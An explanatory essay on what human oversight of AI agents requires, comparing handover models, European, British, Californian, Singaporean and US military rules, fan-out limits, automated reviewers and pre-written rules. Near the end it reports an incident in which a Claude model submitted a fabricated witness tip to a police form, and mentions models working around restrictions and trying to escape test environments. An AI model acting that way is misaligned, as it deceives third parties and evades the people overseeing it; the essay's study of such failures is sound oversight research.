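By the same reasoning, the mailing-list user gave the agent more of the work at 09:10 but didn't hand oversight to anyone. If the agent had replied "I have the mailing list", it would have been accepting the task, but there still wouldn't have been someone else to catch its mistakes. The user could have messaged a colleague at 09:20 to ask them to watch the agent during the call. If the colleague had answered "I've got it", and had the log and a working stop button, oversight would have passed to them. If the colleague hadn't read the message, oversight would have stayed with the user.

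However, an acknowledgement doesn't show that the colleague understands the agent's work. They might answer within two seconds but need ten minutes to read the plan. It would be sensible for the user to brief them first, or to pause the agent until they catch up.

### What users do with agents

These models extend fairly naturally to AI agents, though nobody designed them for that. The table shows what each implies about the user's oversight. The column on British law covers an agent that no regulator has approved for use without monitoring, so the duty never leaves the user. With an approved agent, the duty would return to the user when they took over or when the time limit for responding ran out.

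| What happens | Stages of a handover | British law | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks the user to take over and gets no answer | Not assumed | Duty kept, because it never passed to the agent | Kept by whoever already had the job |
| The user takes over to enter a password | Assumed, but only fully once they know what the agent has done | Duty kept | Assumed once the user confirms |
| The user pauses the agent and later resumes it | Kept during the pause, but relinquished afterwards if they turn to other work | Duty kept | Job kept |
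| The user switches to auto-approve | Kept while they follow the log | Duty kept | Job kept unless another person accepts it |
| The user closes the laptop and the agent runs on | Relinquished, unless an alert can still reach them | Duty kept | Job kept unless another person accepts it |
| The facts change after the user approves a plan | Relinquished if they haven't kept up with the change | Duty kept | Job kept |

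In the last four rows, the user can stop overseeing in practice while the job remains theirs, as the mailing-list user had by 09:31.

The password row describes Operator's takeover mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), users could take control of the browser at any point, and Operator asked them to for logins, payment details and captchas. It also handed control back when it got stuck. While the user was in control, Operator didn't record or screenshot what they typed.

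That protected people's passwords, but the agent missed part of what happened. Suppose a user takes over to log in to a shop and also changes the delivery address. When the agent resumes, it can click on everything but may not detect that the address is different. The handover was sufficient but not full, so the user should tell the agent what they changed. To oversee the agent, the user also needs to stay and follow its work, because typing in a card number and leaving only helps with the task.

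Resuming a paused agent raises a similar problem. A user who pauses an agent because something looks wrong, reads the log and then lets it continue has plainly been overseeing it. Another user might come back from lunch, find the agent paused and click "resume" just to get rid of the message, and the log would record the same click.

A user who turns on auto-approve still needs to watch the agent. The *Explanatory Notes* explain that in a car without authorised self-driving technology, the human driver remains responsible for controlling it properly, and any automation counts only as assistance. An agent on auto-approve is much closer to that car than to one whose driver has become a user-in-charge, because switching on the setting doesn't make the agent any safer.

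Whether closing a laptop stops an agent depends on where the agent runs. An agent running on the laptop may stop halfway through an action, while one running in the cloud may continue, as ChatGPT Work does after the user leaves. Users may well not know which kind they have, so they could believe they have stopped an agent that is still running. A message saying that the agent will continue, and where it will send alerts, would at least correct that mistake.

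Old approvals are harder to deal with because nothing visible happens when they go out of date. Suppose the user approved sending a newsletter to everyone on the list at 09:00, and at 09:15 a colleague added 2,000 people who had asked the company to stop contacting them. The approval is still in the log, but the user gave it for the list as it was at 09:00.

Section 51 of the British Act deals with a related problem. It preserves the immunity of a person who relies on a car's old authorisation if they couldn't reasonably have known that the government had changed or withdrawn it. The roles differ, because the user-in-charge relies on somebody else's authorisation, while the agent relies on the user's. Still, it seems right to excuse a user who had no way of learning about the 2,000 names.

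An excuse doesn't protect the people on the list, though. The Act also requires the government to reduce the chance that people will use a car without knowing its authorisation has changed, and the *Explanatory Notes* suggest switching off the feature remotely. Similarly, an agent could treat an approval as expired once the list has changed, and ask again before sending anything.

### When nobody answers

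An agent that asks for help and gets no reply can continue, pause, or put its work into a safe state and then wait.

Under the British Act, a car keeps driving during the transition period and must then cope safely if the driver has not taken over. The Law Commissions expected it, at a minimum, to come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. A substantial minority of the people they consulted wanted a self-driving car always to be able to get out of the traffic before it stops. The Commissions refused to make this an absolute rule because some motorways use every lane for traffic, so the rule would demand more of the car than of a human driver.

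The Commissions accepted that such a stop might occasionally be illegal or increase the risk to other people. They therefore wanted companies to disclose how likely users are to miss a transition demand, and suggested that the road's systems might help by closing the lane immediately.

An aircraft can't pause in mid-air. Some have Emergency Autoland, which can take control if the pilot is incapacitated, fly to an airport and land. The FAA warns that current versions broadcast over the radio but don't steer away from other aircraft, so other pilots should keep out of the way. An automatic move to safety can therefore depend on people nearby knowing about it.

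Software agents can usually wait for an answer. This removes the main reason for copying the British deadline, under which the duty passes to a person who doesn't answer in time. There is even less reason to treat silence as permission. If an agent asks whether to email 4,000 customers while the user is on a call, it should wait, since the emails can be sent later.

Pausing can still do harm if the agent stops at the wrong point, as with the half-moved customer records. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that a company's online shop uses to reach its payment system. It changes the password in the payment system, then stops to ask the manager a question before updating the shop. The manager is asleep, so no customer can pay until morning. The agent should have asked before it started, or restored the old password before waiting. Its developers need to plan for this by making sure the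 old password is kept.

Sometimes it is best for an agent to continue without waiting for an answer. An agent that orders dressings for a hospital every night shouldn't let the stock run out because a manager hasn't said which of two brands she prefers. It could order the usual brand and leave the question open.

The right default therefore depends on whether waiting or a wrong action would do more harm, which can vary within a single task. During the call, the mailing-list agent could have kept marking possible duplicates, which the user could easily undo, and waited to send the 4,000 emails until the user came back.

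## What do rules on human involvement require of the person?

Suppose the mailing-list agent had asked before sending the emails, and the user had clicked "approve" without reading the question. The user would have been involved, but not usefully. Lawmakers have tried to define in several laws what a person must contribute beyond a click. Few of these laws would have applied to this user, because most cover only decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, and marketing emails rarely do.

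Suppose a recruiter's agent scores 300 applications for a job, then drafts 290 rejections and ten invitations to interview. The recruiter can change any of these drafts before they go out. Some rules require only that she have the power and knowledge to change them, while others require her to review them.

### What Europe's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those intended for recruiting people. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

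Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
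- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The last item covers the earlier case of the half-moved customer records.

Nearly all of this concerns what the recruiter is able to do, so a system could satisfy Article 14 even on a day when she approved all 300 drafts without reading them. The main exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under European or national law.

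The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that deploys an AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so how closely anyone has to watch depends largely on those instructions. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing internal governance rules.

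Sterz and colleagues compared an almost final version of the Act with their four conditions for effective oversight. They found that it covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control fairly well but contains little about fitting intentions. They also found that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. This gap is serious for the recruiter, because a rejection that reads "no relevant experience" is easy to interpret but wrong if the agent couldn't open the applicant's CV.

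None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and missing guidance. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff, so companies must support AI literacy but needn't guarantee any particular level of it. It did not change the requirement for competent and trained overseers, as the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

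There is still little official guidance on what effective oversight means. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. Guidelines on meeting the requirements are to follow. The draft isn't binding, but it is clear that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding a human, because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. That involvement can matter only as evidence that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task.

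Under the draft, if a company presents its general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the agent's purpose, particularly when those uses are foreseeable. Terms of service forbidding recruitment wouldn't help if the company's advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs.

### When a human takes a decision outside the rule

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The prohibition doesn't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision. It also has exceptions, such as when the person affected consents or a contract makes the processing necessary, as the National Law Review explains.

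This gives companies a reason to put a person in the process even if that person does nothing. A strict definition of involvement therefore matters more here than under the AI Act, where adding a reviewer does not exempt anyone from the rules.

European regulators require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), repeats their joint standard that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. When the company assesses the risks of the data processing, it should also record how much people are involved and at what stage.

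The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that a person must have the power to review the result on its merits and change it, and must actually exercise that power. Programming the software or helping to train it isn't enough. Exercising the power presumably means carrying out the review, not changing the result, since otherwise it would be unlawful to approve a correct result.

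On this interpretation, the rejections are solely automated even though the recruiter's name is on every one, because she approved them without reading them. It might be hard to prove that she didn't read them. Approving all 300 drafts in five minutes, an average of one second each, would be convincing evidence, but if she took three hours, a regulator would have to find out what she did in that time.

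The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose score contributed to a woman being refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty under Article 22.

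The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because the humans were following the scores. That is a reasonable warning to banks, but the judgment didn't examine how any loan officer had worked. As with approval rates for coding agents, a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that nobody checked. If the scores were very accurate, a careful officer would also refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

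Under SCHUFA, if the recruiter almost never interviews anyone the agent scores below 60, giving an applicant 58 may already be the decision that matters. She would then need to review the score, because approving the rejection letter would come too late.

### Britain and California

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires anyone judging this to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

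The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Because of the change, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, marked its guidance *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* as under review. The regulator's older guidance on AI gives a fuller account of human review than the Act does. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

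At the same time, the Act made it easier to do without a human. Companies can now make many significant decisions automatically as long as they tell the people affected, let them object, and provide human intervention if asked, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information. A British company therefore has less reason than before to pretend that somebody reviewed each application. But a person may review a wrong rejection only if the applicant complains, and an applicant who doesn't know that her CV failed to open has no obvious reason to do so.

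California's definition of human involvement is the most precise of these. The state's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology falls outside this category if a human is involved, which means the person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

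The recruiter has to meet all three conditions. If she understands the scores and can overrule them but never looks at an application, she fails only the second, though she would have passed the access test. A junior colleague who reads every application but isn't allowed to change a rejection fails the third, but might have passed an attention test.

### Singapore and the Pentagon

Most of these rules predate the widespread use of agents, but Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is specifically about them. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do, assign responsibility for it clearly, and choose checkpoints where a person must approve before the agent continues. The obvious places for these checkpoints are before high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as sending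 an email to 4,000 customers.

The framework treats approval as something that can fail, which is a considerable improvement on counting approvals. It recommends making requests easy to understand, training people to recognise common failures, and regularly checking whether their oversight still works.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify which levels are appropriate, and it doesn't require a person to approve every target. A commander may exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

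The directive demands a lot from the equipment and the people who prepare it, rather than requiring approval for each attack. Operators need training, an interface they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must also stay within a time and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive uses these intentions to limit the machine, whereas Sterz and colleagues are concerned with whether the overseer wants to prevent harm.

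This flexibility is sensible for a ship's defences, which may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But an organisation can also stretch "appropriate" to cover whatever it already does. A recruitment company that adopted the same standard could claim that it exercised judgment by choosing the agent, and then let the agent reject applicants all year.

### The rules compared

In the table, "not separate" means the rule has no requirement of its own for that factor, though another requirement may imply it. The British column includes the regulator's older guidance.

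| Factor | EU AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | Britain | California | Singapore | US weapons directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Stop, override or reverse | Able to change the decision | Able to change the decision | Able to change the decision | Approve at checkpoints | Switch functions on and off |
| Authority | Required | Required | Required | Required | Responsibilities assigned | Held by commanders and operators |
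| Understanding | The system's limits and output | Competence; all relevant data | Interpret and weigh up | Interpret and use the output | Training; clear requests | Training; clear interface |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | Limits on the weapon's operation |
| Attention | Able to monitor | Not separate | Not separate | Not separate | Monitoring alongside approvals | Not separate |
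| Actual review | Two people for some biometric matches | Required to avoid the prohibition | Required for meaningful involvement | Required | At checkpoints | Not for every attack |
| Intention | Not separate | Not separate | Not separate | Not separate | Not separate | The weapon must stay within it |

The AI Act and the weapons directive mostly test what a person could do, while the GDPR and the British and Californian rules also test what the person did. Singapore's framework partly tests both, and its regular checks come closest to testing whether the person's efforts have any effect.

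The difference follows partly from when each rule applies. A provider has to design a system before anyone knows who will oversee it, so Article 14 can hardly require that a particular recruiter read a particular CV. Article 22 applies to a decision about a particular applicant, and whether a human took part in that decision is a question of fact. A company can therefore comply with Article 14 but break Article 22 if it gives its recruiter good controls and she never uses them.

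The requirements in the row on time are the weakest. The United Nations rules for automated cars normally give a driver at least ten seconds to take over, but none of these six rules specifies how long a recruiter should have for each application. A company could give her authority, training and a clear screen, then expect 300 decisions in a morning. A regulator might well conclude that her review wasn't meaningful, but by then the company would already have sent the rejections.

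### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that many rules on human involvement do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. These policies typically allow an agency to use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. But the evidence suggests that people are bad at this work. They accept wrong recommendations, override correct ones, and don't reliably improve with explanations or training.

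If that is right, the requirement reassures the public without making the algorithm much safer. It may also help an agency introduce a system that it couldn't otherwise have justified, and it gives the agency an employee to blame when the system fails. That employee's position is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law helps to create it.

Green wants agencies to show first that using the algorithm is appropriate at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than simply remove the human. The public should be able to examine both before the agency goes ahead. For the recruiter's company, this might mean planting 20 wrongly rejected applications in a trial and counting how many she finds. If she found only three, the company couldn't rely on her job title as evidence of oversight and would have to change the process or give up the agent.

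Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that rejecting oversight altogether would be premature. One success they cite comes from a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of an American child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They also had other information about each family, so they didn't have to rely on the score alone.

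Another success came from changing the person's job. In some classification tasks, software can propose a small set of answers that very likely contains the right one, and a person then chooses from it. People have been more accurate on certain tasks when they had to stay within the set, although this arrangement is more help with the task than oversight.

Green could accept that these replies show oversight can work. They don't show that it works wherever a law requires it, which is what he wants evidence of. His proposal would cause delay, and a small company may find it hard to run a convincing trial. But for systems that decide who gets a job or a benefit, it seems reasonable to expect the organisation to know whether its reviewers catch errors. The AI Act partly avoids the problem because it doesn't treat a system as less risky just because a human is present. It is less clear that companies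 will have to prove that their overseers succeed. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to work out what that means.

### Hundreds of small actions

All the rules about decisions assume that there is an identifiable decision to review. This works when a bank grants or refuses a loan, but it fits an agent badly, because an agent can determine what happens to someone through a series of steps that don't look like decisions.

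Suppose the recruiter's agent takes six actions for each of 300 applications, such as opening the CV, extracting the dates of past jobs and comparing them with the advertisement. Reviewing all 1,800 actions at 20 seconds each would take her ten hours, and she would probably be approving them without really checking long before the end. Reviewing only the 300 drafts is more realistic, but they would show her only the results of any mistakes the agent made in earlier steps.

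The unreadable CV is one of these. The agent fails to open the file, records no experience, gives a low score and writes a plausible rejection. The recruiter can read the rejection carefully and find nothing wrong. California's requirement to consider other relevant information would help if it led her to open the original file, but she would have to do that for every applicant, which is most of the work the agent was meant to save.

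Other steps affect people without being about any particular person. The agent might advertise the job on a website that few older people use, or answer some applicants' questions too late for them to apply. These choices could change who gets the job, but they involve no recommendation that a person could overrule. The secretary agent that gradually turned students away raises a similar difficulty.

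The Commission's draft guidelines would treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company couldn't avoid the AI Act by dividing recruitment into harmless-looking steps. This would determine whether the Act applies to the agent, but not which of the 1,800 actions the recruiter should look at.

Gaube and colleagues suggest dividing oversight into layers. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, another looks for patterns over days or weeks and has the system changed, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A weekly report showing that every applicant with a scanned CV had scored zero would expose the fault much faster than reading rejections one by one.

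But the recruiter can find a pattern without reviewing each person's case. Suppose six of the 290 rejections come from unreadable files and she checks 20 at random. She has about a 35 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. If she does, she can have the fault fixed and search for the others, which is good oversight of the agent. Still, no one has looked at the remaining 270 applicants' rejections, and Article 22 protects each of them individually.

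## Can one person oversee many agents, or an agent too fast to follow?

The recruiter couldn't keep up with one agent that took 1,800 actions, and four more agents would leave her even less time for each. How many agents a person can handle depends on how long each one can work alone and how much attention it then needs. Robotics researchers worked out a formula for this number more than 20 years ago.

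### Five agents, in theory

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", which is roughly how long it can work usefully before it needs its operator again. Suppose an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. It takes up three minutes in every 15, or a fifth of the person's time, so one person could handle five such agents. This number is called the fan-out:

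fan-out = time alone ÷ interaction time + 1 = 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5

The extra one is the agent that the person is dealing with while the other four work.

Interaction time is hard to observe because part of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured fan-out and how long each robot stayed active, and calculated interaction effort from those. A company could do the same with agents.

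Five is optimistic. Someone who returns to an agent after 12 minutes has to remember what it was doing, and if that takes a minute, the fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4. The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time, but in practice two may need it at once, and one has to wait.

The table shows how often this happens in a standard queueing model. The time alone averages 12 minutes and the interaction time averages three, both exponentially distributed, and the person handles one request at a time.

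| Number of agents | Chance that the person is busy when a request arrives | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.6 minutes |
| 3 | 38% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 55% | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 69% | 3.7 minutes |

If at least half of all requests must get an immediate answer, the person can oversee only three agents. Even that limit assumes that the agents run into trouble independently. If the company's mail server fails and all five ask for help at once, the last one waits about 12 minutes.

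Some research suggests that fan-out underestimates how many agents one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest team a person could manage was always at least as big as the fan-out. This can happen in the queueing model because a person with five agents is still idle about 20 percent of the time. Adding a sixth would raise the number of requests they handle by about 10 percent, but it would also raise the average wait from 3.7 to 5.4 minutes. The longer wait may be acceptable if the agents are only waiting for instructions, but not if any of them is doing damage in the meantime.

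The order in which the person answers requests also matters. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* describes an experiment in which operators did worse when they saw one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when they saw the whole queue. Taking the shortest jobs first can get more done, but it may leave the most dangerous one until last. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that failing to turn to an urgent task in time can be catastrophic.

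Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy, so its "time alone" is the time before an agent runs out of instructions. For oversight, "time alone" has to mean the time before a mistake becomes irreparable. The mailing-list agent could work for many minutes without new instructions, but it sent 4,000 emails in 40 seconds. If it might do that at any moment, a person who spends three minutes on each interaction can't safely turn to a second agent.

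Direct measurements of fan-out with coding agents are scarce, but the interviews by Suh and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The participant with the shortest runs needed at least as long to understand each run as the agent took to do it, so the fan-out would be two at most. With 19-hour runs and two hours of reading, the fan-out would be about ten. People with such long runs could have more agents only because they checked each one less often, so they might learn of a mistake most of a day after it happened.

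### One assistant, forty taxis

At robotaxi companies, a few people already look after many machines. The Law Commissions planned for this in *Automated vehicles*, recommending that every vehicle travelling without a user-in-charge have a licensed operator. The operator would need a good reputation, sound finances, a base in Great Britain and professional competence, and would have to submit a safety case explaining why its operation is safe.

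The operator oversees each journey, but its staff don't have to watch the road for each car. They need to be receptive to alerts. The Law Commissions distinguished this remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person steers the car from elsewhere. Remote driving takes far more attention. When researchers measured remote drivers' interventions, they took an average of 161 seconds, and a remote driver can hardly watch other cars during that time.

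Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, relies mainly on remote assistance. When a car's software can't determine whether a lane is closed, for example, it can send a request to a person who sees the car's camera images. The person answers or suggests a path, but the software still controls the car and can reject the suggestion.

In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi business, said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 4 percent, 25 cars would keep one assistant fully occupied, so Cruise's assistants had some spare time. At Waymo's ratio, the assistants would be fully occupied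 if each car needed help 2.3 percent of the time.

Slack matters because many cars can need help at once for the same reason. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. Waymo said that the surge of requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to the congestion. A staffing ratio that works on an ordinary day can therefore be too low when many cars need help at the same time.

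### The assistant or the company?

Any of 70 assistants might answer when a car calls for help. Until then, none of them has reason to think about that car in particular, so it would be odd to call one of them its overseer. The company is a better candidate, because it decides how many people are on shift, what they can see and how long a car may have to wait.

One could object that a company can't notice anything unless some person or instrument does. Saying "the company was overseeing the car" might then obscure the fact that all 70 assistants were busy. The EU's AI Act seems to reflect this worry, since it requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people.

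The Law Commissions considered whether to regulate the organisation or the individual, and the conditions they recommended are clearly meant for an organisation. That seems right, because an assistant can't fix understaffing by paying closer attention. In Tempe, Uber had cut the crew, but the safety driver, not Uber, faced criminal charges.

The company is probably best described as overseeing the fleet, and an assistant as overseeing a particular car while handling its call. But the company should count as overseeing the fleet only if it can say who would have answered a given call and how long they would have taken. If nobody could have answered in time, the company was operating the car without overseeing it.

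### A reviewer that calls the person

A software agent can take many actions while a person reads about one. A common solution is an automated reviewer, another AI model that checks actions before they run and refers only a few to the person.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes such a reviewer in Cursor, a coding tool. Fixed rules or a closed-off environment handle most actions, and the reviewer blocks about 4 percent of those it checks. Only about 7 percent of chats interrupt the user. If chats are independent, someone running ten of them has a 48 percent chance (0.93¹⁰) of not being interrupted.

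The fan-out formula would allow that person a great many agents. But the figures show only how rarely the reviewer calls the user, not how often it should have, so the formula would allow even more agents with a reviewer that never called anyone.

There is a good case for counting this arrangement as human oversight. The user is much like the hotel porter, who can read his novel because he would hear the bell. A person who gets three requests a day can also think about each one properly. And the reviewer may be better at the job, as Anthropic's classifier was at stopping the planted commands.

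The case against counting this as human oversight is that a machine watches for problems. In the 93 percent of chats without an interruption, the user may not have judged a single action, and if the automated reviewer misses something, the user has no reason to look. The user has delegated the watching, like someone who hires a night guard and goes to bed, even if they are willing to answer the phone.

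Both descriptions seem right, but they apply to different actions. The person oversees the actions that reach them and has delegated the rest. They can oversee the reviewer too, but only by checking how well it works. Random checks aren't enough if serious errors are rare. If the reviewer has let through 10,000 actions and two were harmful, someone who checks 100 at random has only a 2 percent chance of finding either. Testing the reviewer with actions known to be harmful would show much more.

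What happens after a block also matters. Cursor's reviewer sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without disturbing the user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter check for models that try to escape from a testing environment or unexpectedly get internet access. This check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

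Letting the agent try again is sensible for ordinary coding work, since most blocked actions are probably honest mistakes. But an agent looking for another route may find one that the reviewer doesn't recognise as dangerous. Anthropic has seen Claude work around restrictions when it couldn't complete a task as given, which it calls "persistence". An agent that seems to be trying to get around its limits should therefore have to stop until a person has checked what it is doing.

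### Rules written beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose that people oversee agents largely before they act. The person writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the mailing-list agent, it might include:

- **Purposes:** remove duplicate entries from the list.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** the agent may edit the list but may not send messages.
- **Considerations:** losing a real customer is worse than keeping a duplicate. This guides the agent in cases that the rules don't settle.
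- **Escalation triggers:** stop and ask before removing more than 50 people.

After each run, or when a trigger stops the agent, the person reads what it did and revises the agenda. For instance, if the agent removed 40 customers because they had changed their email addresses, the person would add a rule about changed addresses before the next run.

A good manager similarly sets goals and limits, leaves people to do the work, and then assesses the results. But Baum and colleagues point out that an employee picks up many of the organisation's unwritten expectations and can discuss them, whereas a person can't rely on an agent to do either. So the person has to write down much more. The setup must also let them state reasons and exceptions, compare the agent's record with the agenda, and make revisions that take effect promptly.

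The best argument for calling this oversight is that it can prevent harm that nobody could catch as it happened. A ban on sending messages, written at 09:00, would have stopped all 4,000 emails if software had enforced it. Checking the log occasionally would have spared very few customers. The person also remains involved, since the agent must check with them in the cases they chose.

But writing an agent's limits would more naturally be called design than oversight. A council engineer who installs speed bumps makes a street safer without overseeing its traffic. If writing limits were enough to count as oversight, an agent's developers would be overseeing every copy of it for as long as it ran, including copies they had never heard of. Limits also cover only the situations their author thought of.

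Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation keeps a documented agenda and a schedule of inspections but the agent's behaviour never changes as a result. On their account, a person who only follows these routines isn't overseeing the agent. The person has to read the agent's record and revise the rules. They also say an organisation shouldn't deploy a system that nobody can properly oversee.

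That condition answers the speed-bump objection fairly well. An engineer who came back every week, looked at where cars had nearly hit people and moved the bumps would have some claim to be overseeing the street, though only from week to week and not as each car passed. Similarly, a user who writes rules and reads the results on Fridays is overseeing the agent's work over time, but may not be overseeing it at 09:31 on a Tuesday unless an escalation would reach them then.

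Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet their conditions, and that high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight should wait until agents meet them. They also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't yet cover a company acting as the overseer, or agents that negotiate with each other, so it can't settle who oversees a fleet of taxis.

### The false tip

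An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen when people set the rules beforehand and review the results much later. On 18 July 2026 the company was running an automated test in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

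Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this in October, along with other cases in which Claude exploited software flaws or got around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police website had marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that nobody forwarded it to the police.

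Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's staff could have stopped the run, so by the access test they were overseeing it. But probably no one was watching, since anyone watching would presumably have reported the tip long before September, and no alert seems to have called them. The staff were in the same position as the mailing-list user at 09:31, except that they took ten weeks to look back instead of 14 minutes.

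They had set rules in advance that the model was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Baum and colleagues would call this a specification failure, because the gap was in the rules themselves. It was also foreseeable, since a model that performs tasks on random web pages will come across a lot of forms.

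In Anthropic's defence, nobody could have read everything its models were doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of those would have needed about 77 working years.

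Automated searches can also miss incidents in transcripts they don't cover. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which the agent turned out to have internet access. That set included one of the break-ins, which happened in January and which Anthropic found in August.

Anthropic oversaw its testing programme in a loose sense, because it eventually reviewed the results, shut down the process responsible and added a check to future tests. But nobody was overseeing the run when the model sent the tip. A review after 72 days can improve the next test, but it would have come far too late to help if detectives had spent August looking for a witness who didn't exist.

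The number of transcripts explains why nobody read this one in July, but it is a weaker excuse for letting the model submit forms to strangers. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. If the test had used saved copies of the web pages, the model could have filled in the same form without sending it to the police.
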